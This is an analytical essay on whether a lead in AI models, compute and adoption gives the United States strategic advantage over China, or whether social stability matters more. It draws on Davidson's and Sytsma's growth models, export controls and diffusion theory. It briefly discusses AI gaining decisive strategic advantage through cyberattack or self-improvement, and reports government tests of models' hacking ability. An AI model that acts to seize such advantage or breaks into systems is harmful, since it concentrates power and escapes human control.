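# Does a lead in AI give a country strategic advantage, or does social stability matter more?

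## The question and the two main answers

Governments and scholars disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) will change the balance of power between countries. One side holds that the country with the best AI will dominate the rest. The other expects several countries to get the technology eventually, and expects the winner to be the society that is best at putting it to wide use without mass unemployment, inequality or political revolt undoing the gains. The argument is mostly about the United States, which has the strongest AI systems at the end of 2026, and China, its closest rival.

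President Donald Trump gave the first answer to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026: "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Stan 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). Two weeks earlier, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). The argument behind these statements is that AI can improve work in almost every field at once, including weapons design and AI research, so a country that is ahead in AI should pull ahead in other fields too, and can use its lead to extend it. The same reasoning underlies the claim by Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, that the winner will have both the strongest military and the strongest economy (Washington Examiner, *America's AI race against China gets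 a boost*). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the best-known extended case for racing on these grounds.

Michael Mazarr, who studies national security at the American research organisation RAND, gives the second answer. He said on RAND's podcast *Policy Minded* (2026), summing up a longer study, that the countries that get a new technology are not necessarily the ones that prosper most fifty years later. Prosperity over that span, he argued, depends on whether a society can reform its schools, workplaces and laws to suit the technology. Shapiro's *The Next Great Transformation*, in The Ideas Letter, reaches a similar view by a different route. It argues that the contest is over who can bring AI into society without provoking a backlash or an institutional breakdown.

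Mazarr and Shapiro both think AI matters to national power. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) call it "a potent new sorting mechanism in geopolitics". They expect the power to come from applying AI to thousands of tasks in business, government, education and the armed forces, which they warn may take longer than some enthusiasts claim.

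Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly a lead in AI could become decisive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. An AI might provide one by crippling an enemy's military command through a cyberattack, or by improving itself until whoever controlled it had a scientific lead that nobody could close. If that can happen within weeks, the quality of a country's institutions over the next half-century hardly matters. Otherwise, the first country to build advanced AI has a head start in a long contest, and institutions have decades to affect the outcome.

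Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, sides with the second camp in doubting that anyone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, but he keeps part of the first camp's view. He prefers to speak of the need to "win the AI future", which includes both building good models and spreading them through society. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes Wang in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, thinks the aptness of the race metaphor depends on whether AI will be a weapon that surpasses even the nuclear bomb, and whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or only in a long contest like the Cold War.

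The choice between these answers affects policy. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN he would not "stifle growth", rejecting calls for regulation and a slower pace from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies. That position is sensible if every month of lead matters a great deal. If social stability matters more, unemployment insurance and retraining are also part of national strategy, and a government that neglects them to go faster may lose the strategic advantage it seeks.

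### The main terms

An AI lead is the gap between one country's best AI systems and a rival's, measured in time or capability. The same time gap can mean a small or large capability gap, depending on how fast AI is progressing. A country six months behind may have systems nearly as good as the leader's if progress is slow, but if progress is fast, its systems may fail at jobs the leader's can do.

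Strategic advantage is a greater ability to get one's way against rivals by economic, military or diplomatic means. It is relative, so a country can grow richer every year and still lose it if its rival grows faster.

Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy uses it, as with electricity and the railways. Mazarr thinks AI has a wider reach than either, since electricity transformed industry but not necessarily education, which AI may also transform. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best human minds, which is further off. The US government has now blurred this distinction. Trump announced at the UN that government documents would use "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the White House's *Lead the World in SI* already does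 so. An American official who speaks of leading in "SI" may therefore mean only today's chatbots and the chips that run them.

Social stability is a society's ability to go through change without lasting unrest, loss of legitimacy or breakdown of government. A stable country can still experience a backlash, which is political resistance by people who lose from a change or fear they will. Workers may strike, and voters may replace the government with one that changes the law, but the country still functions afterwards. A lack of protest doesn't prove that a country is stable, because discontent may be building out of sight.

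### Three kinds of lead

People who say a country "leads in AI" may mean that it has the best models, has the most computing power, or uses AI most widely.

The AI lead defined above is a lead in models, the kind that makes headlines. A single release can change the rankings. Computing power ("compute") is the stock of specialised chips, with the data centres and electricity to run them, on which developers train models and serve them to users. It changes more slowly, since a government can't build a power station in a month. A lead in compute also helps with the other two kinds of lead, because a country with more compute can train larger models and run more copies of them for more people.

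Wide use has a domestic side, which is how many firms, hospitals, ministries and army units have built AI into their work, and a foreign side, which is whose systems other countries build on. The word "diffusion" often covers both, as well as rivals copying a technology. This is confusing, because a leading country wants adoption but fears copying. The Trump administration clearly aims for wide use. Its *AI Action Plan* site says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem", rather than the most capable model, will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. The plan itself, *America's AI Action Plan*, makes it a goal to drive adoption of American systems, hardware and standards throughout the world.

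So the official American case for a lead is broader than the President's slogan, and the two sides overlap more than they seem to. Anyone who counts wide use as part of the lead accepts that schools, employers and public attitudes help decide who is ahead.

### Who leads in late 2026

The United States leads in models and computing power. Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), estimates that American laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts, and that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. In Wang's judgement, China has the better coordinated effort to integrate AI into its economy. China has also added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against about 200 in the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single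 lab*, contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers, of which DeepSeek is the best known. The European Union is well behind both countries in building AI and seeks influence through regulation.

Trump also told the UN that the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). A sevenfold advantage in compute fits that description, but a lead of six to nine months in models fits it only if a great deal can happen in that time.

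### From a lead to power

A lead in AI gives a country strategic advantage only if several things happen in turn. The lead has to last long enough to be used. AI has to spread through the economy, so that firms produce more and the state has more to spend. The country then has to use its technical and economic strength to build better armed forces or gain bargaining power with allies and rivals. Throughout, the society has to stay governable, meaning that its government can still pass budgets, keep order and sustain its policies.

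Governability is more a condition for the other three steps than a fourth step, and trouble at home can disrupt each of them separately. It can shorten the lead. While Bessent was warning of the dangers of losing, American state lawmakers were introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace in response to complaints about electricity bills, water and noise. It can also hinder adoption. Mazarr describes students in California who object when their universities try to mandate the use of AI, and Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84 per cent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Conversion into power abroad requires decades of spending on alliances and deployments, and Shapiro lists public support for such commitments among the things a badly shaken society loses.

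These examples show where to look for threats to the American lead, but they are far from proof that it is about to fail. A restriction in one state may just move a data centre to the next, and people go on to use many things that they tell pollsters they dislike.

Each step depends on the one before it, so someone confident about the first should be less confident about the last. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lead has a 70 per cent chance of lasting, a 70 per cent chance of spreading if it lasts, and a 70 per cent chance of converting into power if it spreads. The chance of all three is then about one in three. Real cases are less all-or-nothing, because a lead that spreads through half the economy still yields some benefit. A lead may also skip the spreading step. A decisive strategic advantage of the kind Bostrom describes would pass straight from the laboratory to the military,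 which is why people who expect one soon have little patience with arguments about adoption and welfare.

### What "stability matters more" can mean

The claim that social stability matters more than an AI lead can be read in three ways, which writers on the subject seldom separate. Each reading requires different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

Stability may be a precondition of power, meaning that beyond some level of disorder a state can't use its technology at all. Shapiro comes close to saying so, writing that weakened states lose geopolitical contests "regardless of their technological prowess". Cases of technically leading countries that turmoil at home left unable to act would support this claim, and cases of countries that gained power despite severe turmoil would weaken it. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't quite show that stability matters more than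 AI. A country that needs both good AI and a working society can't rank them in general, and can only ask which it is closer to lacking. Meeting the precondition also doesn't guarantee power. Shapiro grants that Europe, which has the densest social protection of the three powers, gets stability from it but little influence.

Disruption may instead be a loss to subtract from what AI brings in, with no threshold at which it suddenly becomes decisive. A country's net benefit is then its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and social disruption. The comparison has to include the rival's losses, since its workers lose jobs too. Suppose AI adds 10 per cent to the leader's output and 7 per cent to the rival's, but disruption takes back 4 percentage points from the leader and 1 from the rival. Both end up with a gain of 6 per cent, so the leader has no net advantage. Disruption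 cancels a lead when the leader's extra loss is as large as its extra gain. Defending this reading requires estimates of both in a common unit. Economists can price lost output, but nobody has a good way to put a monetary value on a loss of trust in government.

The third reading is about forecasting, and whether the quality of two countries' AI models today or the capability of their societies would better predict which will be stronger in 2075. Mazarr's remark about prospering fifty years later is a claim of this sort. Testing it requires many historical cases, and measurements of each society that aren't influenced by knowing how it fared. Such measurements are hard to make. From earlier research, Mazarr and colleagues drew a list of seven qualities that competitive nations share, among them national ambition, widely shared opportunity and a readiness to learn and adapt. Mazarr says of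 the last that "you kind of recognize it when you see it". That may be true, but it is much easier to recognise in a country that one already knows to have won. The qualities are also not the same as stability. An orderly society can be stagnant, and an ambitious, inventive one is often quarrelsome, so the historical record could support Mazarr's claim without supporting a government that prizes calm. A good predictor also need not be a cause. Rich countries tend to be both well governed and strong, so good government could forecast strength even if wealth were the only cause of that strength.

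## Whether a lead lasts: copying against compounding

Rivals shorten an AI lead by copying. The leader may be able to lengthen it by compounding, which means using its AI to speed up its own research and spending what AI earns on more computing power. As of late 2026, there is plenty of evidence of copying, but the case for compounding is still mostly theoretical.

### The gap in 2026

The American lead in models, measured in time, has stayed within a fairly narrow range. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months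 behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas, and the model did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August (Digital Today, 2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was six months behind, and he thought four months was the minimum. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might grow to nine months.

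News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look small. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent. These figures can't all use the same measure, because Stanford's figure from April is lower than Bloomberg's for June, even though Bloomberg saw the gap narrowing over the previous year.

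A small percentage gap in test scores is compatible with a lag of eight months, because two models that both answer nearly every question correctly will score close together however far apart they are on harder work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports harder tests, in which the British and American governments' AI institutes asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in, running code the attacker chooses, on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3, which was a few months behind them, never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leaders. It finished the attack once in ten tries, while the two best models finished six and seven times. The institutes tested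 only hacking, so the result may not carry over to other fields, but hacking is among the skills that matter most to a state.

CAISI's comparison covers publicly released models. Any laboratory, in either country, that has a stronger unreleased model is more advanced than the comparison shows.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That agrees with Wang's sevenfold estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner instead of location, and found that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Each of the biggest American cloud companies held more than that, and the Chinese share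 had fallen over time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### How rivals catch up

China has stayed within months of the leader with about a seventh of the computing power, partly because following takes fewer resources than leading.

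Published methods help a follower most when they show that something works. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), gives the example of o1, the OpenAI model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI didn't publish the recipe, but its announcement included a graph showing that performance rose as the model spent more computing power on an answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

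Other developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The UK institute has estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Chinese companies now supply many open-weight models, so the leading country can benefit from them too. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese models in wide use across the American economy and identified no American open-weight model that matched them on price and performance. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American strategy of having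 the best models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. This saves much of the work of discovering how to produce them. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models in this way. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Mowshowitz also thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled", and that it probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from imitation, and an American congressional committee has an incentive to assume the share is large. A follower can imitate only the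 systems that the leader lets people use, so distillation is better for staying close than for overtaking.

Secrets leak as well. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), lists several cases. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and other developers quickly built on it. The same year, an intruder obtained details of OpenAI's internal work. People also carry knowledge with them. As of 2022, 47 per cent of leading AI researchers had taken their first degree in China. A contract can forbid engineers who change jobs from handing over documents, but they still know which ideas work.

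Finally, computing gets cheaper. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability fell 280-fold, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. So a country that arrives late pays far less for the same capability. This doesn't close the gap by itself, because the leader pays the lower prices too and can spend the savings on further progress.

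### Chips and secrecy

The United States tries to keep its lead mainly by restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, the machines for making them, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to AI processors. China's own industry is a long way from replacing what it can't buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028.

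The 1 per cent figure combines two gaps. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get about 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which multiplies to a ratio of about 100 to 1. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. The programming tools for Chinese chips are also unstable and badly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

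China can often get advanced AI chips despite US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Legal sales could add more computing power than smuggling. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. The gap in computing power therefore depends heavily on US export policy, which Washington can change within a year.

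America's chip supply is vulnerable too, because a single Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in its data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A war or blockade around Taiwan would hurt both the United States and China, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply.

Secrecy costs AI developers money in a way that chip controls mostly don't. Developers can stop publishing, watch for customers who seem to be harvesting answers, or hold back their best systems, but each step either loses sales or slows the exchange of ideas they benefit from. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that may set Chinese laboratories back. If distillation is as important as the House committee believes, a successful crackdown should widen the gap within a year.

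### Months or decades

Abiri thinks governments are wrong to count on any of this. Abiri opposes dropping safety rules to win the AI race, which would make sense only if the extra speed produced a lead that rivals couldn't soon erase. Believers in such a lead point to the enormous cost of data centres, chip controls, and the difficulty of replacing AI that a firm has built into its software. Abiri replies that the United States had all these advantages, with about ten times China's computing power and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, and the gap collapsed anyway. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On a well-known test of general knowledge, the lead fell from 17.5 percentage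 points to 0.3 within a year.

Abiri also has little faith in export controls. DeepSeek reportedly spent $6 million training a model comparable to o1, compared with about $100 million for its American competitors, though the full cost of development was probably much higher. It used a weaker chip that Nvidia was allowed to sell to China for a time, and a shortage of chips had forced its engineers to become efficient. A study of thirty semiconductor companies found no sign that controls had slowed innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents.

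The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If the leader has a rating of 1,400, a lead of 1.7 per cent is about 24 points, which means that people prefer its answers about 53 times in 100. That is a small lead, but the percentage is arbitrary, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut it to 1 per cent without changing the odds. The votes also show which answers people like, and the most popular model may not be the one that can do the hardest work. Research spending and patents measure effort, which a firm may have to increase because the controls hurt it.

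Events since February 2025 support half of Abiri's argument. Chinese developers seem to match any given American model within a year, often sooner. But the lag remains because American laboratories have kept improving their models, and CAISI still found DeepSeek eight months behind them in the spring of 2026. A country can stay seven months ahead for decades while its rivals obtain everything it invents. Whether that counts as a durable lead depends on how much a country gains from being seven months ahead, and Abiri accepts that racing might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

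### Growth that feeds on itself

A seven-month lead would be very valuable to a country that could grow fast enough. Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world and so gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

Ordinary growth doesn't allow this. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both grow at 2 per cent a year it will still be eight times the size in a century. Davidson expects AGI, together with robots for physical work, to change the pattern. An economy could then turn output into more workers by building them. The new workers produce more output, which pays for more workers still, so the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. The essay illustrates the idea with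 this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k Y0 t)

Here Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is the strength of the feedback. The economy's growth rate is always k times its output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. If k is 0.02 and the leader starts with an output of 1 and the follower with 0.5, the leader initially grows at 2 per cent a year and the follower at 1 per cent.

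| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.67 | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 5.00 | 0.83 | 6.0 |
| 45 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11.0 |
| 49 | 50.00 | 0.98 | 51.0 |

In year 40 the leader's output is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 and the follower's is 0.5 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.83, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to 6. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 50, which is impossible, so some physical limit must slow its growth before then. Davidson believes that limit may be far off, and that intellectual labour and physical infrastructure could both eventually double in a matter of weeks.

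The follower in this example is always exactly 50 years behind, reaching the leader's starting output of 1 in year 50, but the ratio of the two economies grows without limit. So if progress is speeding up, the fact that the American lead has held steady since 2023 is poor evidence that it is harmless. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Kimi K3, saying that China is fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now".

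Davidson then raises several objections, one of which is that countries trade. Growth depends on all the resources an economy can draw on, so if countries trade freely, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country in it. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the rest of the world could band together and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. (An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives roughly that figure.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

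Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. American chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and if America cut itself off, it would have to rediscover decades of ASML's work. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and if economies were doubling every year, it would soon recover. Knowing this, the other countries might agree to trade on terms that let the leader pull away. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

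Davidson finds the objection that other countries could copy the leader much harder to answer. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century because they could adopt what others had invented, and AGI may make adoption easier. The United States would have a huge supply of artificial intellectual labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. American companies would make the most money by selling their AI's services abroad. In one of Davidson's examples, American AI directs German workers in German factories as they build better robots, and Germany ends up with both the robots and the knowledge of how to make them. A government could forbid such sales, but this would make its own country poorer in the short run, go against the wishes of its companies and many of its citizens, and perhaps send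 the customers to China.

Members of a bloc might also refuse to leave the rest of the world behind, for fear that some of their partners would later do the same to them. If 51 per cent of the world can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later leave the remaining 25 behind. Davidson doesn't think this fear would stop a single country, whose government can prevent a split, or a bloc that shares an ideology.

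Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if a government made a determined, well-coordinated effort to block copying and kept it up for years. The most likely version is a group of democracies extending today's chip controls to AGI itself to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also manage it, since it could overrule the companies that wanted to sell.

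### When feedback beats copying

Davidson does not estimate how fast copying works. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026), an economist at RAND, models copying and compounding together to find the conditions under which each prevails. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which economic feedback keeps widening the leader's advantage until nothing the follower can afford to do will restore the balance. The term covers only economic strength, and the study leaves open whether a country could turn such an advantage into military or political control.

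The model tracks the gaps between two blocs, a leader and a follower. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap is the difference in how much of it they use, and the hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and electricity available to run it. Where investment is slow to respond, there is also a gap in ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. Together these produce a gap in income per head.

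Each gap tends to close by itself as the follower copies the leader, but the gaps also widen one another. Better technology leads to more deployment, which produces data and experience that improve the technology. Higher income pays for more hardware, which permits more deployment. If AI is good enough to do AI research, a technology gap can also widen itself through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster.

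In the simplest situation, after any initial head start has ended and while hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the race:

change in technology gap = a × (technology gap) + b × (deployment gap)

change in deployment gap = c × (technology gap) + d × (deployment gap)

The letters a to d replace Sytsma's Greek symbols. Copying makes a and d negative, so on its own it shrinks each gap. If a is −0.14, for example, copying would halve the technology gap in about five years. The positive numbers b and c measure how strongly use improves technology and how strongly better technology increases use. If a and d are both negative, the gaps widen when b × c is larger than a × d, meaning that the two feedbacks together are stronger than the two rates of catching up. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, copying is fast, with a and d both at −0.2, but b and c are both 0.9. Since 0.81 is larger than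 0.04, the leader pulls away even though everything it invents leaks out. In another, a and d are both −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. Since 0.005 is smaller than 0.0625, the lead fades. If a is positive, as in an intelligence explosion, the gaps always widen.

Sytsma works through four cases, according to whether investment responds quickly or slowly to productivity and whether hardware is plentiful or scarce. With quick investment and plentiful hardware, the condition above determines the outcome. Slow investment with plentiful hardware delays the divergence in incomes but can't prevent it. With quick investment and scarce hardware, the leader is held back at first because it can't deploy more AI than its chips will run. But scarcity can also become a barrier to the follower if the leader's higher income lets it build capacity faster. With slow investment and scarce hardware, higher income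 still leads to more hardware and better technology, which in turn raise income, but with longer delays.

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years, and the leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead. Investment was quick in half the runs and slow in the other half. In about 21 per cent of the runs, the gaps closed. In about 28 per cent, they were widening but had not become extreme, and the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer after 20 years. In the other 51 per cent, the leader ended up at least 100 times richer. To get there from parity, it would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than its rival for two decades. A longer head start hardly changed how often the gaps widened, but it made them more severe. With quick investment, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold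 gap rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a two-year one.

These shares depend on the ranges, so they are not the odds that the leader wins. The range that matters most is the one for a, the technology gap's effect on itself, which runs from −0.3 to 0.5. Five eighths of that range is above zero, so about five in eight runs contained an intelligence explosion from the start and were bound to diverge. Those runs account for 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without an intelligence explosion, only 82, or about one in 18, reached a hundredfold gap, and slightly more than half converged. The upper limit of 0.5 is a guess, which assumes among other things that a quarter of the speed-up in the leader's software research stays out of the follower's reach. In the model, leads usually fade or grow slowly without an intelligence explosion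 and usually grow quickly with one, so what a reader should conclude depends on how likely they think an explosion is.

The equations also make divergence more likely by keeping the rate of catching up the same however far behind the follower falls. A follower might plausibly copy harder as the gap grew, since there would be more to copy. Sytsma notes that many of the runaway gaps would then settle at some large but finite size.

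Sytsma then took the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap, restarted them from the point when the leader was five times richer, and let the follower respond. Denial, which restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and data-centre construction, prevented a hundredfold gap in 30 to 93 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, depending on how forceful it was. With an intelligence explosion under way, even the most forceful version succeeded only 11.5 per cent of the time and otherwise delayed the gap by 1.3 years on average. Containment, a milder policy that keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, did much worse in both cases.

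Acting before the gap reached fivefold helped most in an intelligence explosion, where denial was least likely to work. The most forceful denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower began early, and its success rate fell quickly after that. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. That seems right for explosions, but in the slower runs the most forceful policy worked nearly as well when it came somewhat later, and strong action worked far better than weak action. Those results come from only about 80 runs.

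Sytsma advises watching the strength of the feedbacks more than the size of the lead. One such feedback would be AI income paying for more hardware, and there may already be signs of it. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI, and China's share of the world's AI chips has been falling. However, export controls alone would produce the same pattern. The technology gap has shown no clear tendency to widen, so if this feedback is operating, it has not yet outweighed the effect of copying.

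### What the models leave out

Neither Davidson nor Sytsma accounts for domestic unrest. In Sytsma's model, each bloc puts its resources to their best use, without interference from strikes or elections, and its AI works as its operators intend. Sytsma notes that the model omits costs such as retraining, structural unemployment and social adjustment, which might create political limits on deployment. Davidson considers domestic politics only as an influence on whether a country would try to block copying. American voters and companies might object to shutting out fellow democracies, but a junta wouldn't need their approval.

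The test of denial and containment gives some idea of what a backlash could do, because slowing the leader has the same effect in the model whether a foreign rival or the leader's own citizens do it. If people resisted AI at work, improvements in the technology would increase its use by less. That resembles containment, which seldom prevented an extreme gap. Resistance to data centres and AI research would be more like denial, which often prevented one, except in an intelligence explosion. But for a backlash to narrow the gap, the follower would have to escape a similar one at home, and the model can't show whether it would.

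Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible, though deployment raises income less while human work still matters. With perfect replacement, nothing limits how much the leader can gain by adding more AI. But, as Sytsma points out, people would then have economic value only as owners of capital and AI systems. Most people own little of either, so the assumption under which deployment raises the leader's income most is also the one under which the most people could lose their livelihoods.

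## How a lead becomes economic strength

A better AI model makes a country richer only when people put it to work. Political scientists disagree about which uses matter most. One theory is that a country gains most from the new industries a technology creates, which would favour the country with the best AI laboratories. A rival theory is that it gains most from using the technology across all its existing industries, which would favour the country whose builders, hospitals and insurers do most to change how they operate.

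### Two theories of technological leadership

The conventional account, leading-sector theory, holds that in each industrial revolution a few new industries grow much faster than the rest of the economy, and the country that dominates them early becomes the leading power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers rose through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". The usual examples are British cotton textiles, German chemicals and Japanese consumer electronics. A government that accepts the theory will pay for elite research and try to stop its inventions from leaking abroad.

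Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this account in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding said on the ECIPE podcast *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* that the country that came out ahead in past industrial revolutions was not always the leading innovator, but it always led in spreading a general-purpose technology through its own economy. Ding calls this "diffusion", which here means adoption at home, not copying by rivals. The two theories differ on four points.

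| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Almost at once | After decades |
| What gives a country its advantage | Inventing or selling something first | Adopting it most widely |
| Where growth appears | One or two new industries | Most of the economy |
| Whose skills matter most | The best scientists and inventors | A large number of ordinary engineers |

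Ding's claim is narrower than the book's title suggests. It covers how new technology made one country more productive than its rivals, but not the other things that make a great power. Ding chose productivity because countries have usually gained economic leadership first and then turned it into military and diplomatic influence.

### How adoption raises productivity

A technology that modestly raises productivity across most of the economy can add more to national output than one that transforms a single industry. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new technology doubles productivity in an industry that makes up 2 per cent of the economy. National output rises by about 2 per cent. If another technology raises productivity by only 10 per cent, but in industries that make up 60 per cent of the economy, output rises by 6 per cent.

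Such gains arrive slowly because each industry has to reorganise before it benefits. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine drove every machine through a system of shafts and belts. Factory owners at first used electric motors to drive groups of machines, which left much of the old arrangement in place. The large benefits came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole floor. According to a book review published by the IMF (2024), the electrical generator dates to 1871, but American industry electrified widely only decades later. Computers also took time to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom came in the 1990s.

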